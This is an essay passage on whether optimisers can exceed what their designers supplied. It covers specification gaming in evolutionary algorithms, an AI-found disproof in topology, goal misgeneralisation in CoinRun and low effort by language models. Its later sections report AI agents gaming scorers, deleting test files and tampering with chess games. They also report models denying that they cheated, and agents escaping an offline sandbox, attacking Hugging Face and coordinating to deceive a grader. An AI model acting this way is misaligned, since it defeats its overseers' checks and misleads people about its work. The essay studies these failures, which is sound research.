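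active information = log₂(q / p)

In Ashby's example, a random guess at Green's number has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being right, while a secretary with a directory will almost certainly find it. The active information is log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits. Dembski and Marks add that good searches are rare among possible searches, so finding one blindly would be at least as hard as finding the target. They conclude that the information a search needs must come from outside the search.

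Their argument works well against a program by Richard Dawkins that evolves random letters into the line "Methinks it is like a weasel". A random string of that length has about a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of matching the line. Dawkins's program finds the line quickly because it compares each attempt with the finished line, which Dawkins had typed in.

In 2007, Häggström, who later defended the orthogonality thesis against Müller and Cannon, criticised Dembski's use of the no-free-lunch theorem. He argued that there was no good reason to treat all fitness functions as equally likely, because organisms with similar DNA tend to be about equally fit. Evolution can use this regularity without anyone putting it into the search.

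Another critic, the blogger DiEb, objects in *A Smörgåsbord of Search Algorithms* to how Dembski, Marks and their co-author Winston Ewert define a search. Normally the target is whatever scores best on the function being searched, but their definition allows the target to be something else. In one of their examples, a blinded armadillo gets home by rolling downhill, which works only because its burrow happens to be at the lowest point. DiEb points out that if the burrow were elsewhere, the armadillo could find the lowest point and still not be home. An algorithm that uses only the function's values cannot detect that it has missed a target defined separately.

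A commenter on the post replies that engineers often face this situation. They may optimise a substitute because what they care about is too hard to calculate, or because their measurements are noisy. That seems right, and Wiener's bottle factory is an example. But then the definition doesn't support the view that search returns only what the designer intended. In DiEb's example, someone wants the sentence "I really do not like weasels" but scores candidates by how well they match Dawkins's line. The program will return Dawkins's line, which is in the scoring function but isn't what its designer wanted.

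Even if Dembski and Marks are right that the information must come from somewhere, it needn't come from the designer. Ashby would say that his secretary made a 15.6-bit selection, and Dembski and Marks would say that the directory supplied 15.6 bits. Either way, the bits didn't come from Ashby, who didn't know the phone number.

### Information that takes work to extract

A defender of the bounded view might reply that chess differs from a telephone directory. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, and the value of every position follows from the rules. If so, the games it played gave it no information that the designers hadn't already supplied in some form.

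This reply has some support from standard information theory, which holds that deterministic processing can't increase the total information in its input. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) presents this classical result as a paradox. The theory doesn't account for how much computation it takes to get something out of the input. For example, a cryptographic generator uses fixed rules to turn a short secret seed into a very long string. In the classical sense, the string contains no more information than the seed and the rules. Without the seed, however, nobody with a realistic amount of computing power can tell the string from random digits.

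That kind of unpredictability isn't useful knowledge, so *From Entropy to Epiplexity* distinguishes it from structure that an observer with limited computing power could learn. It illustrates the difference with three deterministic, equally short rules that repeatedly update a row of cells. Rule 15 produces little apparent randomness and little structure, rule 30 produces much apparent randomness but little structure, and rule 54 produces both.

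The same distinction applies to systems that learn from data they generate. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that language models can improve this way only if their own data is neither too simple nor too hard for them to learn from. A chess program that played only random moves against itself and learned nothing from the results would never improve, however many games it generated.

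So whether AlphaZero's designers supplied its skill depends on what "supplied" means. They supplied rules from which the skill follows, but they couldn't have stated the skill or used it themselves. In the same sense, a teacher who writes down the axioms of geometry supplies every theorem, including those that nobody will prove for a thousand years. If supplying rules counts as supplying all their consequences, then a machine produces only what someone supplied, but we learn nothing from this about what it might produce.

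### Searching for a new search space

In all of these arguments, the set of candidates is fixed. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, in *The Creative Mind* (1990), asked what happens when a thinker changes it. She uses the term "conceptual space" for a structured style of thinking, such as tonal music or the chemistry of a particular period. In exploratory creativity, someone finds a new idea within the space, as when a composer writes an original piece by the established rules of harmony. In transformational creativity, someone changes a rule that defines the space and can then have ideas that were impossible before. Arnold Schoenberg did this when he dropped the requirement that a piece have a home key.

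On Boden's account, it might seem that a program can explore its designer's space but never transform it. Geraint Wiggins, a computer scientist who studies creativity, showed in 2006 that the two are less different than they look. He describes a creative system with a universe U of all possible ideas and three sets of rules:

- R determines which ideas in U belong to the current conceptual space.
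- T determines how the system moves from one idea to another.
- E determines how good an idea is.

In exploratory creativity, a system uses T to look for ideas that score highly under E. To transform the space, the system has to replace R or T, and it can search the set of possible replacements too. Transformational creativity is therefore exploratory creativity at a higher level, where the candidates are sets of rules.

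A board game designer could search for interesting positions under the usual rules of chess, which would be exploration. They could also search possible rules and find a better game in which pawns move backwards. This would be a transformation of chess, but still an exploration of the set of all board games.

Wiggins's account makes it easier to see how a machine could do what Boden describes, but it also makes it easy to defend the bounded claim against any possible evidence. Suppose someone says that a program can never leave its search space, and an engineer shows them a program that rewrites its own rules. They can reply that its real search space was the set of possible rules. If the program then changes how it chooses rules, they can define the search space one level higher. Samuel could have argued the same way about programs that modify their own rules.

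A claim defended this way is the weak reading again, which is true by definition, so no observation could count against it. To make it testable, its defender has to name the set in advance. For example, the claim that Samuel's checkers program would never change how much weight it gave to a factor was testable, and it was wrong. The claim that the program would never use a factor that wasn't on Samuel's list was also testable, and it was right as long as the list was fixed.

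A higher-level search still needs a way to judge the rules it finds, and Wiggins's scheme allows that method to differ from E. If the system judges new rules only by whether they lead to ideas that E already rates highly, it has changed its space but kept its goal. If its standards also change, its goal may change too. Deutsch thinks people create their objectives as they go along, which would be an example of the second case.

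### When the outputs are text or programs

The size of the search space seems to matter much more for language models. They produce text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible outputs of 1,000 tokens, whereas a typical chess position has about 35 legal moves.

This comparison isn't quite fair, because it sets a whole text against a single move. A thousand choices in a row from 35 options would give about 10¹⁵⁴⁴ sequences, which is still vastly fewer than the number of possible texts. But we learn little about a system by counting its possible outputs. There are more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible black-and-white pictures 129 pixels square, and an old television showing static displays a new pattern many times a second. A program that picks tokens at random has the same set of possible outputs as the best language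 model. Like Ashby's cubic centimetre of air, it could in principle output the answer to almost anything, but it would be useless for answering questions.

How the outputs can be used matters more. A sequence of chess moves can only be a game of chess, but a text can be a proof, a contract, a threat or a computer program, and a program can set up another search with its own candidates and its own objective function. A model that writes and runs code can therefore create new search spaces without access to its own rules. The code is ordinary text output to the engineer who built the model, but it makes a large difference to what the system might do.

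The weak reading therefore rules out much less for a language model than for AlphaZero. AlphaZero's outputs all encode chess moves, so it will never write to its opponent. A language model's outputs are all text, which excludes very little that can be put in writing. The model may not write everything equally well, and its text has an effect only if someone reads it or something runs it. The effects it can reach therefore depend on its tools and readers as well as its vocabulary.

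A broad format also doesn't show that a model has broad goals. A notebook can hold any kind of writing, but someone who uses one only for shopping lists may not want to do anything more with it.

### A proof that nobody had

Mathematics is an unusually clear test of whether a search can find something its designers lacked, because a computer can check the result. In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which had been one of the main open problems in topology.

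The ordinary sphere is the two-dimensional surface of a ball. The four-dimensional sphere is the surface of a ball in five-dimensional space. Two spaces have the same topology if we can match their points one to one, continuously in both directions. They are smoothly equivalent if some such matching is also smooth in both directions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function y = x³. This function is smooth and has a continuous inverse, the cube root, but the graph of the cube root is vertical at zero, so the inverse isn't smooth there.

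According to the conjecture, any smooth space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to that sphere. A single exception would disprove this, but proving that a space is an exception requires ruling out every possible smooth matching between it and the sphere. Mathematicians do this with an invariant, a quantity that must be the same for any two smoothly equivalent spaces. If the two spaces have different values, no smooth matching exists.

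The model's six papers construct such exceptions, known as exotic spheres. OpenAI also released a proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, and the proof passed Lean's check. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026), by Go Check Yourself, counts 1,075 files of OpenAI's Lean code that the proof uses, directly or indirectly.

No person had this proof until the model found it, although the format and the rules of logic already allowed it. A Lean proof is a finite piece of text, so any programmer could write a short program that generates every possible text in order of length, runs Lean on each, and in principle eventually finds one that works. But with 50 symbols to choose from, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ possible texts of only 1,000 characters, so the search would never finish in practice. Being able to write that program doesn't mean the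 programmer already had the proof.

OpenAI's engineers also built on earlier work. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, recognised the lead paper's method. It follows a programme that Morrison had helped to develop, using "lasagna modules", which Morrison had defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich to tell four-dimensional spaces apart. The Lean proof takes a different route, through objects called monopoles. People had therefore supplied some of the main tools, as they do for nearly every human mathematician, but not the argument that completed the proof. It would be odd to credit that argument to OpenAI's engineers merely because they had trained the model. OpenAI made this distinction about earlier results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, where it took responsibility for the proofs' correctness but said that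 claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how it came about.

The proof is strong evidence against the idea that a search can return only what its designer already knew. It is much weaker evidence about whether an optimiser's goals are limited to those its designer supplied. The model answered a question that mathematicians had been asking for decades, and a proof of the opposite result would have answered it too. Nothing about the discovery suggests that the model had any goal other than solving the problem, or that it had any goal involving topology afterwards.

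An earlier release allows a rough comparison of how much people and the model each selected. In October 2026, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems from a list of about 4,000. Picking one problem from that list is a 12-bit selection. By Ashby's measure, picking one 1,000-token text from all possible texts of that length is a selection of about 16,600 bits. That figure overstates the mathematical skill involved, because many texts would express the same proof and much of any text is predictable. Still, the comparison shows that choosing the question supplies very little of the answer.

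*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number of results at 372 out of 4,000 problems, or about 9 percent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of work by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The model could write any sequence of symbols in response to every problem, so the breadth of its output format can't explain why it succeeded on some and failed on the rest.

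## Means that designers did not foresee

OpenAI's engineers got the proof they wanted, although none of them had thought of it. Optimisers also reach their stated objectives in ways that their designers would have forbidden if they had thought of them, which AI researchers call specification gaming. The term concerns the means a system uses, whereas in goal misgeneralisation a trained system pursues a different end.

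A result can be unforeseen in three ways. It may fall outside the options the designers intended. It may be an output that they thought they had excluded but that the formal space still contained. Or it may be the kind of output they expected, but have effects that their model of the system left out. Engineers can address the first by changing the objective, the second by shrinking the set of outputs, and the third by learning more about what the outputs do.

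### A circuit that used the physics of its chip

Many of the best-documented early cases come from evolutionary algorithms, which score a population of candidates, copy the better ones with small random changes, and repeat. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used one to design an electronic circuit, testing every candidate on a real chip instead of in a simulation.

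The chip was a grid of small cells whose functions and connections could be changed by loading new settings. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, configured by 1,800 bits. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by setting its output to 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Engineers would normally use a clock or a timing component for this, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, while the tones vary about 100,000 times more slowly. Many people thought the task was impossible.

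The algorithm started with 50 random settings. Each circuit received five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and its score was

score = 1/10 × |k₁ × (total output during 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (total output during 10 kHz bursts)|

Thompson made the constants k₁ and k₂ slightly different so that a circuit that only passed its input to its output would score zero. Without this correction, tiny measurement effects gave these useless circuits a small advantage, and the search got stuck on them. The formula also ignores the sign of the difference, so a circuit could use the high voltage for either tone. The best circuits swapped from one to the other partway through the search.

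There are roughly 10⁵⁴² possible settings. Thompson ran the search for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks and about 250,000 tests. The best of the first 50 circuits put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 3,500 the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

Thompson then held cells at a constant value to find out which ones the circuit needed. It needed only 32, and some of these had no wired path to the output. Holding one cell constant badly disrupted the circuit, even though that cell's signal was not routed anywhere. He suggested that such cells might affect their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

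The search stayed within the permitted options, which included every setting because none could damage the chip. But it went beyond the chip makers' model of what the settings do. They had designed the cells to work as digital logic, in which a cell has no effect if nothing receives its signal. The algorithm measured only the output voltage, so it kept whatever worked. Thompson had hoped for something like this, since he designed the experiment to let a search use the silicon's natural behaviour freely. He did not foresee the circuit's details, but it was the general kind of result he intended, as move 37 was for AlphaGo's designers.

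The circuit also relied on conditions that nobody had specified. It worked over the 10°C range that the chip had gone through during the search, but made occasional errors when Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. When he loaded the final population onto another part of the same chip, the previously best circuit scored about 7 percent lower. He proposed testing future circuits on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that a circuit could not do well by exploiting the peculiarities of a single chip.

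### An oscillator that turned out to be a radio

Thompson's circuit did the job he wanted. Six years later, Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* described circuits that scored well without doing what they were meant to do.

Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, with a frequency of 25 kHz. Oscillators usually get their timing from a capacitor, and he wanted to do without one. His evolutionary algorithm connected ten transistors through a board of electronic switches and scored each circuit with this formula:

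score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

In this formula, a is the strength of the output, k is a constant and f is the average frequency over 20 readings taken in 2 milliseconds. The fraction f_min / f_max divides the lowest reading by the highest, so it is largest when the frequency is steady. A steady 25 kHz wave maximises the second part of the formula. A wave that averages 20 kHz but varies between 15 and 25 kHz scores 0.6 × 20,000 instead of 1 × 25,000, or 48 percent as much.

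Half of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored highly even though their frequency fluctuated rapidly. They were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory rather than generating a wave themselves, and metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial. The signals were steady enough to score well during the 2 milliseconds of measurement.

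Layzell had made this possible by rewarding a strong output even if it was only noise. He did so because an oscillator was very unlikely to appear by chance, and the search needed something easier to start from. He had also foreseen that a circuit might pick up an outside signal, but the only one he had thought of was mains electricity, which alternates at 50 Hz in Britain. To block it, he scored any circuit with a frequency of 60 Hz or less only for the strength of its output.

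Every switch setting was permitted, but the radio crossed the other two boundaries. Layzell intended the circuits to generate a wave, not receive one, and his model of what the settings could do did not include the computers across the room. Other circuits also depended on their surroundings. One group worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because current flowed to earth through it. Some of the oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

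Bird and Layzell argue that such a result is practically impossible to produce in a simulation, because a programmer has to specify in advance how the surroundings can affect the simulated circuit and will include only what seems relevant. Their attempt to simulate a successful oscillator failed, even though they included all the stray capacitance they expected the real circuit to have.

"The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors" compares the radio to a device that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Pask put platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution, where threads of iron grew along the paths that carried the most current. He rewarded good behaviour by supplying more current. Within about half a day the threads had grown into a structure that could tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone, although he had not specified what form such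 an "ear" should take. The permitted options were all the structures of iron thread that chemistry allows, so saying that the device never left them amounts to saying that it obeyed the laws of nature.

### Loopholes in simulations and tests

A simulation restricts what can affect what, but its programmer may be wrong about where the restrictions are. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of evolutionary algorithms that surprised the people running them.

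In 1997, Robert Feldt wanted software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. His simulation gave better scores to landings that put less stress on the aircraft and its pilot. He expected a long search, but solutions with near-perfect scores appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. These solutions created enormous forces that would have been disastrous in a real landing. They scored well because the program could store numbers only up to a certain size and larger ones rolled over, so it sometimes recorded a huge force as zero.

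Feldt's search produced software that used an effect that existed only in the model, whereas Layzell's produced circuits that used a physical effect his model lacked.

Several other cases in the collection also arose because the researchers had asked for something different from what they thought they had asked for.

| Task | What the search found | Boundary crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Make a six-legged robot walk without its feet touching the ground | It flips over and walks on its elbows | Intended options |
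| Repair a faulty sorting program so that its output is never out of order | The program always returns an empty list | Intended options |
| Find an arrangement of carbon atoms with very low energy | All the atoms occupy the same point | Permitted options as the physicists understood them |
| Move a box around a table with a gripper that can't open or close | The arm hits the box in a way that forces the gripper open, then carries the box | Modelled effects |

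The elbow-walking robot isn't an example of specification gaming. Its designers had asked for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each of its six feet touches the ground, and had assumed that it could not walk without any foot touching the ground. Lehman and colleagues count its gait as a legitimate solution that exceeded expectations. The sorting program's use of an empty list was just as unforeseen, but it is clearly gaming, because the repaired program was supposed to sort.

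The gripper example is especially relevant to the idea that designers can limit a system by removing options. The researchers had disabled the gripper, so they expected the arm only to push the box around clumsily, but it could still grasp by using movements they had left in place.

The repair program, GenProg, also shows that a search can find outputs its designers never thought of as options. In another experiment, it scored candidates by comparing their output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many obviously broken programs suddenly had perfect scores. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and with nothing to compare against, the test gave full marks to every program. The researchers intended to search for repairs, but the search was among programs, which can also delete files.

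### Winning a board game without playing it well

Sceptics about Omohundro's chess machine doubt that a program built to play a board game could find ways of winning outside the game. Lehman and colleagues describe a partial counterexample. Risto Miikkulainen's 1997 AI class at the University of Texas at Austin ended with a tournament in which the students' programs played a version of noughts and crosses on an infinitely large board. The first program to get five in a row won.

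Most students submitted programs that searched through possible moves. One entry was a neural network trained by an evolutionary algorithm. It took the board as input and returned a move, and its encoding of moves happened to allow extremely large coordinates. The algorithm arrived at a very distant first move, which won many games because the opponents' programs expanded their stored board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match.

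The network did not need any representation of computer memory. It had no more information about the world beyond its board than the chess program that Müller and Cannon describe. The useful information came from the results of games, because networks that made distant moves won more often and the algorithm kept them. Similarly, Layzell's algorithm found an aerial without any representation of radio.

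So a game program can win by an effect outside the game even if it can only output moves and consider the board. It was enough that the moves affected something outside the game and that the measure of success counted the results. AlphaZero's moves had no such effect in training, or at least nobody has reported a case in which they interfered with the computer that ran them. AlphaZero played against itself, and its permitted moves were limited to the squares of an ordinary board.

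Müller and Cannon could fairly reply that the network had only found the trick by chance. It couldn't have planned the crash, and if the other students had given their programs a fixed limit on board size, it couldn't have devised an alternative. That supports their claim about what a narrow system can consider. But it also means that we can't infer what a system can do from what it can consider. The network had information only about the board, but its designers would have been wrong to conclude that it could affect only the position on the board.

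The case is less informative about the network's goal. "It wants to get five in a row" predicts its first move badly, since a stone far from all the others is little use for making a line. "It wants to win" predicts the move better, but so does "it has a habit of opening with a very distant move". We could test these two explanations by playing the network against an opponent that doesn't crash. A network with only a habit would keep making the distant move and lose, but the evolutionary algorithm would stop favouring such moves once they stopped winning. By the test Kenton and colleagues proposed, the goal of winning belongs more clearly to the training process than to the network.

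Researchers had given the language models that tampered with a chess game general access to a computer, so the models could do things other than make chess moves and could read about their situation. They did not need an evolutionary search to try the tampering thousands of times before one of them used it.

The models in this experiment could do much more with the computer than make chess moves, so the result does not show that any chess-playing program can act outside the game. A program that can output only legal moves in an isolated game could not do this. The experiment does count against the more general claim that a goal of winning at chess only makes sense as a choice among chess moves. The models were given a goal in terms of chess, and some of them pursued it by other means once those were available.

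### How often AI agents cheat

AI developers usually use the term "reward hacking" when language models working as agents game a specification. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often different agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 percent. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8 percent, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

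The test covers three kinds of cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte item that another team was still using. This freed up space, and the agent had permission to delete files, but whoever set the task presumably meant files that nobody needed.

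Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, and the uncertainty around the 4.1 percent rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. That range is too wide to rank models with similar scores, but the difference between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be due to chance.

Rates of cheating also depend heavily on the task and the instructions. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they had seen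 any teammate's work. This instruction arguably invited some of them to cheat, since it made passing the tests the standard for success.

A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was running agents on a cybersecurity benchmark in an environment that was supposed to be offline. According to Faisal, the agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. Contacting an outside company was not among the options OpenAI had given the agents, and OpenAI thought it had made this impossible.

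### Whether only foresight failed

William Punch ran the search for carbon-atom arrangements for a group of physicists, who asked him why his algorithm had violated the laws of physics. His team replied, "Why did your physics model not catch that edge condition?" The physicists corrected the model, but the next search found low-energy arrangements that broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

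Someone who believes that an optimiser stays within the options it was given can again reply that it did so in every case here. Thompson's chip ran settings that he had allowed, the network's encoding allowed the distant move, and OpenAI's agents used a route out that the engineers had left open. On this weak reading, only the designers' foresight failed. Lehman and colleagues lend this some support, since they define surprise in terms of the experimenter's expectations rather than the algorithm.

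This view discourages people from imagining that a program has developed a will of its own, which was Samuel's worry, and directs them to something they can fix. The researchers who used GenProg changed their scoring or banned certain behaviour, and eventually got properly repaired programs.

Critics can object that a bound explains nothing if nobody can state it in advance. Two more cases that Lehman and colleagues collected show how hard it can be to state the bound, even for someone who is trying.

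Peter Krcah wanted to breed simulated creatures that jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. Some creatures evolved a heavy head on a long pole. They kicked the pole upwards as they fell over, and scored nearly ten times better than before without jumping.

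Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever one mutated, he tested it separately and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the inputs he always used in the test. He changed the test so that its inputs matched the ones the programs normally received. They then evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time, so that a program had a fair chance of passing the test and copying itself quickly afterwards. He finally succeeded by tracking each family of programs as it ran and removing any that outpaced its ancestors.

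Both researchers understood their systems well and had just seen a loophole, but each left another open in the next attempt. The later loopholes seem obvious once we have read about them, but Lehman and colleagues warn that this is partly hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable something was after it has happened.

Designers can state some bounds, so the critics' objection is too broad if it means that they never can. Thompson could have described every permitted option exactly, since each was a string of 1,800 binary digits. From this he could have correctly predicted that no circuit would change the settings of cells outside his corner of the chip. But he couldn't have listed everything that those settings would do in real silicon. Similarly, designers of language models can usually state which outputs are possible, but it is much harder to state the effects of those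 outputs, which are what people normally care about when they ask whether a system will keep to its task.

Designers of AI agents often use written instructions to try to set narrower limits on what the agents may do. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested such instructions on 22 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks. When models received no warning, they had cheated on 37.1 percent of the tasks they appeared to pass. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, four cheated more under one of the stricter prompts than without it, and the remaining cheating shifted towards other methods.

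We would expect that shift if some models were trying to pass the task and took another route when one was closed. There could also be a more mundane explanation, for example that the models had several separate habits and the prompt suppressed only some of them. Lists of forbidden behaviour are also limited to what their writers have thought of. Efroni built a set of tasks with known loopholes partly to measure whether a prompt can prevent exploits that its writer did not anticipate.

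A complete list of permitted options would still leave much of the behaviour unexplained. Gray Swan tested its models on the same 25 scenarios, with the same loopholes, and one model cheated in fewer than 1 percent of runs while another cheated in most of them. On the middle reading, a goal is only a preference among permitted options, so the two models could have different preferences. That is consistent with the results, but it means that the preferences alone explain the difference in behaviour.

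Vaid found some evidence that such a preference can also carry over to options that weren't on the original list. Agents first worked on a problem where some saw a teammate's accepted cheat and others saw an empty record. They then moved on to a new problem with no teammates' work to copy. There, 70 percent of the agents that had seen the accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. A list of what the new problem permitted would have been the same for both groups, but knowing what the agents had seen earlier helped predict which were more likely to cheat.

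## Ends that designers did not specify

The agents in Vaid's experiments were told to get an accepted solution, and they cheated to get one. They used unwanted means, but they may not have had any end of their own. In the imaginary maze that Hubinger and colleagues described, by contrast, a system rewarded for reaching doors may end up seeking red objects instead. In 2021 researchers reported real systems that behave much like this, and others have since looked for unspecified ends in language models.

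### How to find an end that nobody specified

If two ends lead to the same behaviour in every training situation, nobody can tell from that behaviour which one a system has. An experimenter has to change the situation or add options until the two ends lead to different actions, and then see which outcome the system still steers towards.

A system may stop working in a new situation, and then we learn little about its ends. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls this a failure of capability generalisation. In goal misgeneralisation, the system stays competent but pursues an outcome its designers did not intend. It therefore scores badly on its training reward, whereas a system that games its specification scores well.

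A system may reliably cause an outcome without aiming at it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance and also destroys Alice's car. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to burn anyway, so destroying the car was a side effect.

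Ward and colleagues turn this into a definition. An agent intends to cause an outcome *o* with an action *a* if some other action *a′* would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause *o* too. By this definition, agents intend their means as well as their ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, since it would skip that step if it were sure to have them anyway. The experiments Kenton and colleagues proposed could show whether the robot also wants beans for their own sake.

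### Moving the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game. A character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to reach a single coin, which is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so a system can train on a huge variety of them, but the coin is always at the far right.

Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network for 200 million time steps on 100,000 video game levels with a coin at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward. They then put the coin in random places that the character could reach. The network still handled enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

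Counting coins alone would not have revealed this, because a character on its way to the far end often runs into the coin by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained network got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The small difference may only mean that the trained network was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

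Modest changes to the training levels gave very different results. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of them made the network much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a network that trained with coins scattered across the rightmost 20 percent of each level. In testing, it coped with coins anywhere in the level, so the goal it had learned extended beyond the positions its designers had supplied.

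The reward in the original experiment matched exactly what the designers wanted, so rewriting it would not have helped. In the training levels, the reward did not distinguish between the two goals, and going right appears to have been easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues trained a network to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 percent of the cases they counted, so it was following colour more than shape.

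In another game, the network earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the network still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it already had. The network seemed to pursue keys for their own sake, although they had been a means of opening chests.

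### Whether "go right" is an end or a habit

The CoinRun network may have a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles, rather than having "go right" as an end.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the network was heading for the wall at the end of the level. They made the wall permeable, so a network aiming for it should have stopped there or come back. Their network reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right. This is good evidence that the wall was not its goal, but a habit of moving right would produce the same result.

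A network that aims to get as far right as possible should go left when it has to get round an obstacle, whereas one with a habit of moving right might not. That makes a maze a better test than a game in which the way forward is mostly to the right. Langosco and colleagues trained another network in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the network still went to the corner. Each maze had a different layout, and the route to the corner could involve going down or left, so a habit of pressing "up" and "right" would often have failed. This network's behaviour is much easier to explain by an end, namely reaching the corner rather than the cheese.

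Looking inside the CoinRun network does not settle what goal it was pursuing. The network has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward and helps to adjust the actor during training. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were highest when the character was just to the left of the wall, and that the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. The critic therefore assigned high value to the wall, but the actor moved the character straight through it. Only the actor controls the character after training, so the critic is a poor guide to what the network will do.

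Langosco and colleagues also suggest using Orseau's comparison between agents and devices to separate ends from habits. They tried this on paths they had constructed through a small grid. A direct path to the place where the goal used to be was millions of times more probable for an agent than for a device. For a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route, the probability that it came from an agent was about 7 percent. They did not apply the calculation to the CoinRun network, so the result doesn't show whether "go right" would count as an end.

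### Whether language models try their best

A language model's instructions can state an end in words, which seems less ambiguous than a coin beside a wall. The model may still have other ends that compete with the instructions. One way to look for these is to test whether the model fully uses its abilities.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured this with the formula

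goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose that random choices produce towers 15 cm high on average, and that a model could manage 17 cm if it used all its abilities. If its towers average 16 cm, its score is 0.5. A less skilled model can still score 1 if it does as well as it can. The formula therefore separates effort from skill, unlike the score that MacDermott and colleagues proposed.

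In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement was typically off by about 10 percent, so it needed to take several. Everitt and colleagues first asked the model only to estimate the height of a block. They then simulated the towers it would have built if it had estimated heights as accurately when choosing blocks, and compared these with the towers it actually built.

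Researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025, all of which are now several generations old. Every one took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task. In one run, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, went ahead without them and built a poor arrangement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing their best. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained far below what it could have achieved.

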